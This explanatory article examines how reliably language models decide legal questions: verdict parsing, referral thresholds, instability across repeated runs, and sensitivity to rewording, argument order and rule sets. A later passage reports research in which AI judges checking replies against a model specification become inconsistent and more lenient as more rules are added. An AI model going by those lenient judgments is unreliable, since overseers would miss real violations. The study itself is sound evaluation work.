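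ThinkJev, which has no connection with TypeSafe, first gets a direct answer from an open model. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, the model reasons about the case and the system reads the answer probabilities again. On 8,359 test decisions, ranging from general exam questions to chess puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B was right 62.2% of the time when it answered directly and 82.7% when it always reasoned. The combined system was right 81.6% of the time.

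Ding and colleagues wanted the model to reason on at most half of the decisions, but it did so on 62.4%. Low confidence in a direct answer indicated that the answer was likely to be wrong, but not that reasoning would correct it. For example, the system sent almost all chess puzzles for reasoning, but accuracy on them rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%.

They also set the threshold in a different way, to limit the error rate among the direct answers that the system accepts. Starting from the strictest threshold, they loosened it step by step for as long as a statistical test on cases with known answers supported the limit. With a 5% limit, Qwen3.5-27B could answer 24.5% of the test decisions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. A court could use the same method to decide which cases need no further review, but it would need enough decided cases. Supporting a 5% limit with 95% confidence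 takes at least 59 independent cases with no errors, and a 1% limit takes about 300.

### Reading the verdict from the text

When the model writes text, a program still has to find the verdict in it. Besides YES and NO, the program should record at least three other results:

- **Unreadable:** the marker is missing. If the answer reached the length limit, the builder can raise the limit and run the case again.
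- **Refusal:** the model or its provider declines to answer. In Demir's tests, a content filter blocked one passage from a criminal case.
- **UNDECIDED:** the model considers the case but does not choose. This includes hedged answers such as "YES, if the defendant has a fixed address", which a search for the word YES would record as a clear verdict.

Many providers let a builder restrict the output to a fixed format. Demir did this because some models otherwise wrote an explanation before the answer. A builder who wants a chain of thought should put a field for it before the verdict. The format should also allow UNDECIDED. If it allows only YES and NO, a model that would have hedged has to pick one, and the record won't show that the answer was uncertain.

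How researchers count missing answers affects the scores. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B gave no valid answer for 6 of 123 contracts. Counting these as wrong, as they did, gave an accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 79.1% if all six had been right. Duan and colleagues also counted invalid answers as wrong but left them out of the calibration error, so a model that gives invalid answers on the hardest cases could look better calibrated than it is.

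### Forcing a choice or referring the case

In a hypothetical set of 100 appeals, a system decides 70, gets 63 of those right, and marks the other 30 as undecided. If forced to decide those 30, it gets 18 right, while a human reviewer gets 24 right.

| Treatment of the 30 undecided cases | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Leave them out | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Force a choice | 81 of 100 (81%) |
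| Refer them to the reviewer | 87 of 100 (87%) |

Every row uses the same model. An accuracy of 90% means little if readers don't know that the system left 30% of the cases undecided.

Demir tested whether models decline to answer when they should. Models had to choose which of five holdings a court had cited a case for, or answer "none of these." In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. The six ordinary language models, running with little reasoning, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions, and Jev did so in 30%. But Jev also answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six.

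Jev's caution gave it little advantage over Gemini. Demir's figures imply that each picked a wrong holding in roughly 18% to 19% of all questions, because Jev made more mistakes when the right holding was on the list. Perplexity's decision model was more accurate than Jev (73% to 64%) but picked more wrong holdings overall. On the same figures, Jev is the better choice of the two if a wrong citation is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an unnecessary check by a lawyer.

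A second model can help decide which cases a person should see. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This method cannot catch the remaining wrong citations because both models made the same mistake.

The cost formula also applies to referral. With the same costs of 3 for wrongful detention and 1 for wrongful release, and a review that costs 0.3 and is always right, detention has a lower expected cost than a review when 3 × (1 − p) < 0.3, or p > 0.9. Release has a lower expected cost than a review when p < 0.3. The system should refer everything in between, including many cases that a single threshold of 0.75 would have settled. If reviewers also make mistakes, the expected cost of those mistakes raises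 the cost of a review, and the range narrows.

Referral also needs a rule for what happens to defendants before a judge reviews their cases. Keeping them in jail until then is in effect a temporary NO to release. The rule also affects consistency. In the bail study, a worse record sometimes changed the model's answer from NO to UNDECIDED, so a system that releases undecided defendants would have freed those people because of the worse record.

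## Whether the same case gets the same verdict twice

Language models can give opposite verdicts on identical text. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often this happens with hard legal questions.

### Five hundred split appeals

The researchers started with 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, which usually hear cases in panels of three judges. In each case one judge had dissented, so the question was hard enough for judges to disagree. OpenAI's o1 condensed each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names of people and organizations, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data.

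Each question ended with an instruction to think step by step about which party should prevail. The answers were often long, so the researchers asked the model in a second call to name the winner. They ran every question 20 times on each of three models, at temperature 0 and with the other settings chosen to minimize randomness. A question counted as unstable if at least one of the 20 verdicts differed from the rest.

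| Model | Unstable questions | Verdicts that matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

These percentages are higher than the chance that two runs disagree, because even on a question that splits the model evenly, two runs disagree only about half the time. Two runs of Gemini would therefore have disagreed on at most about a quarter of the questions, and two runs of Claude on about 5%.

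Claude was by far the most stable model, but it matched the courts only slightly more often than a coin toss would. High agreement with the courts was unlikely because one of the three judges on each panel had disagreed with the result.

All three models were unstable on a question from *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. Colorado* (1994). Colorado had refused to release the names of people facing traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who planned to send them advertising. Lawyers who wanted the names argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The case depended largely on whether the restriction went further than necessary to serve the state's interest. GPT-4o's stability on this question was 60%, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 50%. The models found the restriction no broader than necessary when they decided for Colorado, and too broad when they decided for the lawyers.

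A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments or interests. A judge who saw only one answer would have had no way to tell that the model could argue the other side just as competently.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Temperature 0 removes chance from the choice of tokens, but the calculations behind that choice can still differ slightly from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

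The order of the additions changes because a provider's server processes users' requests in batches. The software arranges the additions differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that commercial models vary at temperature 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not check the cause in their experiment because the models were proprietary. Some providers let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only that choice and does not affect rounding.

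Rounding differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable, as "therefore" and "however" might be in a legal analysis. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. But a single changed token can change everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total, the 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers.

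When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in output when one request in a batch had to be repeatable, because every other request slowed down too. The slowdown may be why providers rarely offer this option. A court that ran an open model on its own machines could accept the slower speed.

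A court that uses a hosted model also depends on the provider to keep the same version available. Ayyagari (2026) planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a comparison of models on Google's cloud platform, but the platform retired that version during the study. An appeal court might therefore be unable to rerun a decision made a year earlier.

A close decision is just as arbitrary when it repeats exactly. If two continuations are almost tied, the software will select the same one every time, but a trivial change of wording could still make it select the other.

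### Newer models and steady averages

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 500-question study with models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from outside law. Ayyagari had four models choose the better of two responses to a user's request, ten times each at temperature 0. On one standard test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Because two models from the same company can differ this much, a builder has to measure the stability of the particular model in use. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

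The variation had little effect on overall results. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts but ranked the same models highest in all ten runs. Wang and colleagues ran their sentence-labeling test ten times and got accuracies between 73.7% and 75.6%. They describe this as high reproducibility, but similar accuracy across runs doesn't show that individual sentences kept their labels.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 cases. Its accuracy will usually be within about 2.5 points of 80% on each run, but two runs will give different verdicts in about 32% of the cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), because the errors fall on different cases each time. Something like this happened in *Judge AI*, where GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with the same 100 seeds, they found no significant change in how far the model followed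 precedent or sympathy, but 24 of the 100 outcomes were different.

### How many runs a test needs

If a model answers YES with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7, that is 42%. A party who dislikes a YES from this model has an 83% chance of getting at least one NO in five more runs. A court should therefore set the number of runs in advance and record them all.

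Repeated runs can miss a verdict that a model gives only rarely. If a model departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, 20 runs will all agree about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), making the model look perfectly stable. Five runs will all agree 77% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing the rarer verdict at least once requires 59 runs. The true shares of unstable questions in the 500-question study are therefore probably higher than reported, especially for GPT-4o and Gemini. Many of their unstable questions had only one or two dissenting runs, so 20 runs probably missed the dissents on other questions.

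Repeated runs on the same case disagree more often at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests and found that the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A builder should test stability at the temperature the finished system will use.

### Whether reasoning makes verdicts more stable

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran no direct answers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether the step-by-step instruction raised or lowered stability.

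Chain-of-thought prompting could in principle make repeated verdicts more or less consistent. At temperature 0, a direct answer depends on one token choice, so it can change between runs only if YES and NO are nearly tied. A 400-token chain of thought involves 400 choices, and a near-tie at any of them can change the analysis that follows. But reasoning can also lead different chains to the same conclusion. If the question is whether an appeal was a day late, a model that guesses may vary from run to run, while one that counts the days should usually get the same answer.

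Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found more variation in reasoning models. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model built on Qwen had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary Qwen model, but on a larger set of 500 problems, the figures were 1.0 and 0.8. The two models were also trained differently, so the gap may not come from reasoning alone. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation in both.

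Other results favor reasoning. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also gave 50 of their questions to the reasoning model o1 and found 14 of them unstable (28%). The rate for GPT-4o was 43%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. o1 was more stable even though OpenAI fixed its temperature at 1, which should have made it less so. Because o1 and GPT-4o are different models, the researchers could not tell whether o1's reasoning explained the result.

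*BrainBench* (2026) tested models on common-sense puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on was the most consistent model relative to its accuracy, ahead of the same model with thinking off. With thinking on, it scored 74.0% for consistency and 80.3% for accuracy. These puzzles have correct answers that careful reasoning can find. Reasoning may not settle a split appeal in the same way, because sound arguments lead to both verdicts.

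*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about text, such as whether it was harmful. It used three types of prompt, one of which asked for a chain of thought, and ran each model five times at temperature 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% and differed by no more than 0.37% across the prompt types. But every prompt required an explanation before the verdict, so even the simplest one produced some reasoning first, and the study did not compare chain of thought with answering directly.

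To test whether reasoning changes how often verdicts flip, a builder could run the same cases at least 20 times with reasoning on and 20 times with it off, at the same temperature. If a second call extracts the verdict, the builder should also repeat that call on a single saved analysis, because the extraction might return different verdicts when the analysis is evenly balanced.

### What majority voting can and cannot do

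In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of thought from the same prompt at a temperature above 0 and returns the most common final answer. It suits arithmetic because correct chains all end in the same number, while mistaken ones tend to end in many different numbers. The method loses part of this advantage on yes-or-no questions because mistaken chains all end in the same wrong answer.

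If each run answers YES with probability p, the probability that a majority of n runs (an odd number) answers YES is

P(majority YES) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs answer YES. With p = 0.7 and five runs, the result is 0.837. Two separate votes of five then disagree with probability 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%. The table gives the chance of disagreement for other cases.

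| Chance of the more common verdict in one run | Two single runs | Two votes of 5 | Two votes of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 3% |
| 55% | 50% | 48% | 42% |

Taking a majority vote over several runs helps least when the model's verdicts are almost evenly split. If the model reaches one verdict in 55% of runs on a case, two votes of 25 runs each will still disagree 42% of the time, even though each vote takes 25 times as much computation as a single run.

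Voting also makes the verdict more repeatable, whether or not it is right. If a single run gives the right verdict on a particular case 40% of the time, a majority vote of 25 runs gives it only about 15% of the time. With enough runs per vote, the system would give the same wrong verdict on that case almost every time.

The system also has to choose which chain of thought to show with the verdict. If the vote is three to two, the system will presumably show one from the majority, and a reader will not see that two others reached the opposite result. The record should include the vote and at least one chain of thought from the minority.

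### Whether variation marks the hard cases

Some variation between runs may be useful if it helps a court identify close cases. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) make a similar argument about contracts in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest of the text. They argue that lawyers and judges can decide when to be skeptical because model uncertainty can be measured. If parties agree to consult several models, Arbel and Hoffman would have courts look more closely when the models disagree. Their proposal compares different models rather than repeated runs of one model.

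*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports the idea that verdicts change between repeated runs when the case is close for the model. Jev, the typed decision model, graded the same set of answers five times. About 3% of its judgments changed at least once, all on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

A case on which a model gives unstable verdicts is not necessarily a hard case in law. In the 500-question study, only 24 questions were unstable for all three models. The expected number would be 11.5 if each model's instability were unrelated to the others', so the overlap was greater than chance would predict, but most of the instability was specific to one model. The study may understate the connection between instability and legal difficulty, because all its questions were hard. A test that mixed unanimous and split appeals would show whether models' verdicts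 are less stable when judges disagree.

Steady verdicts are also weak evidence that a case is easy. Claude gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 447 questions, although a judge had dissented in every case. Its verdicts matched the court's 52.9% of the time overall, so at most about 59% of these unanimous verdicts can have matched. Agreement between different models is similarly weak evidence. In Arbel and Hoffman's test of six models on 119 contracts, all six got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong answer. A model-assisted review classified the hidden terms in all five as departures from the usual commercial or legal rule.

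A flip is therefore a good reason to send a case to a judge, but it shouldn't be the only one. A system that referred only unstable cases would have let Claude decide most of these split appeals without a judge.

Human judges also disagree with one another. When a panel splits two to one, two of its judges chosen at random disagree two times out of three, which is more often than two runs of any model could on the same yes-or-no question. This comparison favors the models because the researchers selected cases in which judges had disagreed. It also compares different judges with repeated runs of one model. The proper human equivalent would be one judge deciding the same case twice, which is hard to test because the judge may remember the first decision.

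The nearest evidence concerns irrelevant influences on judges. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study in which favorable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and recovered after meal breaks. They also cite a reply that attributes much of this pattern to the order of the cases. Even if the effect is real, it shows that similar cases may get different rulings at different times of day, not how often a judge would rule differently on the same case if it came up again.

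Courts accept that two conscientious judges may weigh the same arguments differently, and appeals and panels exist partly for that reason. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme point out that Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had tossed a coin to resolve a child custody case. When a model's verdict depends on how busy a server is, something unrelated to the case decides it, as with the coin toss, even if the written analysis reads like a conscientious judge's.

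## Rewording, reversing and combining questions

A verdict can also change with the wording or arrangement of the question. A tester can detect this by asking about one case in several ways and checking whether the verdicts are consistent. The monotonicity check in the bail study tested consistency across altered criminal records. The tests below keep the facts the same and change the question, the order of the arguments or the number of rules the model considers at once.

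### A test set for one case

Suppose Lena rents an apartment from Marcus, and clause 4 of the lease forbids her to keep a pet without his written consent. She looks after her sister's dog for three weeks without asking him. Marcus sues, and the question is "Did Lena breach the lease?"

| Test | New version | What the verdicts must satisfy | When a mismatch is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Did Lena break the terms of her rental agreement?" | Same verdict | The new wording changes a fact or a legal term |
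| Opposite question | "Did Lena comply with the lease?" | Opposite verdicts | The burden of proof moves to the other side |
| Reversed order | Lena's argument comes before Marcus's | Same party wins | One argument replies to the other and makes no sense first |
| One rule or many | "Did Lena breach clause 4?", with only clause 4 in the prompt | A YES here requires a YES on the whole lease | Another clause creates an exception |

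Paraphrases need care because "kept a dog" and "looked after a dog" may differ in law. Opposites are harder to write because, if the evidence is thin, the right answer may be NO to both "Has Marcus proved that Lena breached the lease?" and "Has Lena proved that she complied?" The true opposite of the first question is "Has Marcus failed to prove that Lena breached the lease?"

If the system produces probabilities, the probabilities of YES for a question and its opposite should add up to 1. Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.7 when asked whether there was a breach and 0.5 when asked whether there was compliance. The sum is 1.2, so the model leans toward YES whichever way the question is put. Averaging 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 gives a probability of 0.6 for breach. This averaging cancels the lean if it is equally strong in both versions.

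The same text can also produce different verdicts, so the builder should run each version several times rather than compare one YES with one NO. If the original question gets 18 YES verdicts in 20 runs and the paraphrase gets 9, the wording almost certainly matters, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

### Changes of wording

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit described asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", a word that mattered to an insurance claim. Newsom suggested that language models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of legal texts. According to Harvard Law School, his writing inspired a researcher, Chen, to test whether popular models could pass as an "ordinary reader". Chen argued that the models are less stable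 than many people assume.

A judge who asks a model one question cannot tell how it would have answered a slightly different one. The judge could also ask whether "landscaping" includes installing a trampoline, or whether a typical homeowner would call the work landscaping. The homeowner question is not a strict paraphrase, since a policy can define a word differently from everyday speech.

The effect of rewording a case depends on which words are changed. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested paraphrases on 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used a version of BERT, an older type of model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, so there was no chain of thought. When they reworded one randomly chosen fact in each case, the prediction flipped only if the original probability of a violation was close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most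 weight, half of its "no violation" predictions became "violation", and 7% flipped in the other direction. They checked by hand that the new wording kept the original meaning.

Random paraphrases can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is. Fluri and colleagues could look inside BERT to find the fact it weighted most heavily, which users of commercial models usually cannot do. A lawyer could instead pick out the facts the case depends on. In Lena's case, these are the length of the dog's stay and the lack of consent, so rewording the description of the apartment would be a weak test.

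### Asking the model to consider the opposite

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make models more consistent by changing the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, such as whether women would hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. For 175 questions they also asked the opposite, and measured the size of each violation as

|P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|

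A violation counted as strong if it was above 0.2. A second test compared different wordings of 104 questions, and a third used 51 sets of linked probabilities that should obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

The original prompt already asked for a chain of thought. The revised prompt told the model to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together, so that it would reason about the same pair whichever question it received.

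| Model and prompt | Opposite questions | Paraphrases | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, considers the opposite | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, considers the opposite | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |

With the new prompt, GPT-4's strong violations fell from 19 pairs to 5 on opposite questions but rose from 13 questions to 18 on paraphrases. The rise could be chance, although GPT-3.5-turbo's results moved in the same direction. Fluri and colleagues treat this as a small piece of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency does not necessarily fix others. They also told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering, but this did not clearly help with paraphrases.

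Both prompts asked for reasoning, so the experiment shows the effect of what a model reasons about, not the effect of reasoning itself. The models are also old, but the experiment is still a good reason to rerun the whole test set after every change. For example, telling the model to set out the case for compliance as well as the case for breach may make its answers to opposite questions more consistent but its answers to paraphrases worse.

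### Reversing the order of the parties

The best legal evidence on order comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The study used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments for the parties, and others acted as judges. Many of the 20 judge set-ups came in pairs, with the same model using more reasoning in one and less in the other. The prompt told each judge to think step by step and to put only the winning party's name on the last line.

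In one experiment, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The table shows six of the set-ups.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversal | Wins for the party listed first | Share of runs with the usual verdict, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
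| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 25.9% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

Reversing the order of the parties changed most of GPT-5 nano's verdicts, even though it chose the party listed first about half the time. It apparently favored the first party in some cases and the second in others. A builder who checked only the overall rate would think order had no effect, so detecting the effect requires comparing the two verdicts in each case.

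Some of the changes are ordinary variation between runs. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each judge returned its usual verdict when it saw the facts without any arguments. They conclude that reversal had a substantially larger effect than this variation in almost all set-ups, but this is doubtful for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave its usual verdict in 92% of baseline runs, which implies different verdicts in roughly 8% to 15% of repeated pairs, so ordinary variation could explain the 11.2% of its verdicts that changed after reversal. Claude Sonnet's baseline of 97% implies different verdicts in only about 3% to 6% of pairs, well below the 18.1% that changed after reversal.

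A simple safeguard is to ask the question in both orders and accept a verdict only when the same party wins each time. With Claude Sonnet, this rule would have sent about 18% of these appeals to a human judge. These were hard cases, so a court with a more typical mix might see fewer referrals.

### Whether reasoning makes verdicts agree

Suttle and Lillis did not test a judge that answered directly, so their results do not show whether reasoning reduces the effect of order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this outside law. Thirteen models compared chatbots' answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and each model compared every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one model.

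Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, the lowest rates of the thirteen models, compared with 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat. Feng and colleagues also checked whether each model's preferences could form a ranking, which requires that a model preferring A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. On a typical hard question, about four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts would have had to be different for them all to fit any ranking.

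In the standard prompt, Feng and colleagues told the models to give a detailed explanation before the verdict. When told to give only the verdict, most models became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B became 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. The researchers conclude that weaker models need the explanation for hard comparisons, but some of the strongest can do without it.

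The paper's own figures make that conclusion less clear. With explanations, Qwen3-30B gave conflicting verdicts on 41% of hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%, so the supposedly weaker model was more consistent. DeepSeek-V3's consistency may have fallen less because it was already so low. The instruction also removed only the visible explanation, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models, could still have reasoned in hidden text.

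Using fixed criteria helped more reliably. The researchers had the model write its judging criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. This reduced conflicts between its judgments in the two answer orders by 16.1% and contradictions in the rankings by 11.0%. They infer that models otherwise change their criteria to suit each pair. A longer chain of thought improved OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b only slightly.

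For Lena's case, the equivalent would be to define "keep a pet" once and use that definition in every version of the question. A lawyer could write the definition, or the model could write it for a lawyer to check. If the definition is wrong, the verdicts will be consistently wrong.

### One rule alone or among many

A lease, a statute or a prison code contains many rules, and a language model can check them one at a time or all together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that the two methods often give conflicting verdicts. Their rules govern the conduct of AI systems, and none of their test cases is a court case. The study is relevant because the models answered a yes-or-no question about whether conduct broke a set of written rules.

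The researchers reduced OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, to 57 brief rules such as "Do not lie" and "Comply with applicable laws". They collected 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system, many from real conversations. Six models judged whether the AI's reply violated the rules: Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model judged every exchange five times at temperature 1, and the reported results are averages.

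In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old who won't sleep. The AI replies that it generally is, suggests a dose and says it would probably try melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when given all 57 rules, including that one.

The consistency requirement is the same as for clause 4 and the whole lease. With YES as 1, UNSURE as ½ and NO as 0, the verdicts must satisfy

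V(all rules) = max(V(rule 1), V(rule 2), …, V(rule 57))

A model that finds a violation of any rule when it checks the rules separately must also find that the set as a whole was violated. The models broke this requirement in roughly 10% to 30% of the exchanges with two randomly chosen rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the model saw the full set, and the rate was nearly always lower. Many of the largest drops involved rules about style, such as "Be warm", but the models also became more lenient about the rule on preventing imminent real-world harm. In another exchange, a user who has been drinking asks whether to take over driving from a husband who is drunker, and the AI says yes. GPT-OSS-120B judged this a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behavior when it saw that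 rule alone. When it saw all the rules, it described the advice as encouraging safe behavior.

#### Agreement within one answer

In one version of the test, the models had to write a verdict on each of the 57 rules before giving an overall verdict. The overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts in the same answer, so the models could combine individual judgments correctly. Their overall and individual verdicts conflicted only when Liao and colleagues asked about each rule in a separate prompt.

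The verdicts on individual rules influence the overall verdict just as a chain of thought does, so after 57 NOs another NO is very likely. A separate prompt about one rule doesn't contain those verdicts, so the model interprets the rule without their influence. A reviewer who read only the long answer would find it consistent, even though the same model would have answered YES to one of the rules if asked about it separately.

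Some of the increase with more rules is arithmetic. Suppose each separate check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation. With 57 checks, the model will find at least one false violation in about 68% of the exchanges (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The increase therefore doesn't prove that each extra rule makes the model more lenient about the others. The lower violation rates for individual rules are better evidence of leniency.

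The study also doesn't establish which verdict is right. A model given only one rule may apply it too readily. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers read a provision in light of the whole text. If clause 9 of Lena's lease lets visitors' animals stay for up to a month, then the NO on the whole lease is correct and the YES on clause 4 alone is wrong. The researchers partly allowed for this by including any rule that the tested rule mentioned. They are concerned that a model may invent an exception that is not in the text.

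No comparable test seems to exist for statutes. If a bail system showed the same leniency, a longer list of grounds for detention could make the system less likely to detain anyone, even though adding a ground should never reduce the chance of detention.

#### Prompts, training and clearer rules

Telling the model to judge every rule before giving its overall verdict reduced inconsistency in Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it in Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Without that instruction, the models often skipped rules. Gemma usually examined only the ones most likely to apply, and Olmo sometimes spent so long on one rule that it never reached the rest.

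Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the one implied by its earlier verdicts on the individual rules. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model's overall verdict differed from the original model's in 36.4% of cases, but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules changed. The researchers say they could equally have trained the individual verdicts to match the overall one. In a legal system, that choice would affect how strict the model is, so a court should not leave the choice to a developer.

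Clearer rules also helped. The researchers used Gemma to rewrite the rules and to search for exchanges where the rules' meaning was still unclear. Out of all 500 exchanges, the two best rewritten sets resolved conflicting verdicts in 17.8% and 21.4%, and introduced a conflict in only 4.0%. Both sets stated which rules took priority and added exceptions.

Stating which rules take priority does not always help. The original Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels, and restoring those levels helped three models, made two worse and left one about the same. Because a builder cannot rewrite a statute, a lawyer can add a note to the prompt saying, for example, that clause 9 overrides clause 4 for visiting animals. The builder then has to test whether the model applies the note.

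Checking the rules separately is practical when there are few of them. A lease with 12 clauses needs 12 extra prompts, and the builder can send any conflict to a lawyer. For a code with thousands of provisions, someone first has to select those that might apply, and the system may miss one at that stage.

### When a better argument changes the verdict

A party's argument is meant to influence the verdict, so it isn't a neutral rewording of the question. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the quality of the argument matters. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each appeal. For each trial, the researchers picked a random case and gave the judge one argument for each side, each written by a different model.

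Each advocate appeared on both sides of the cases. If the quality of the arguments had no effect, every advocate should therefore win about half its trials. For two advocates who won m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the researchers defined persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Persuadability is the distance between an advocate's win rate and an even split, so an advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a persuadability of 0.25. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

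In Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026), Suttle says that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in letting the parties argue. But a judge should not be swayed by an advocate's exceptional skill. The researchers also warn that a persuadable system could favor parties with better lawyers or better AI tools.

Whether the models' sensitivity is a fault depends largely on what persuaded them. In Lena's case, an argument that points out clause 9 gives the judge a reason to change the verdict, but a more elegant account of clause 4 doesn't. The appeals in the study also had no agreed right answer, so a change of verdict was not necessarily a mistake.

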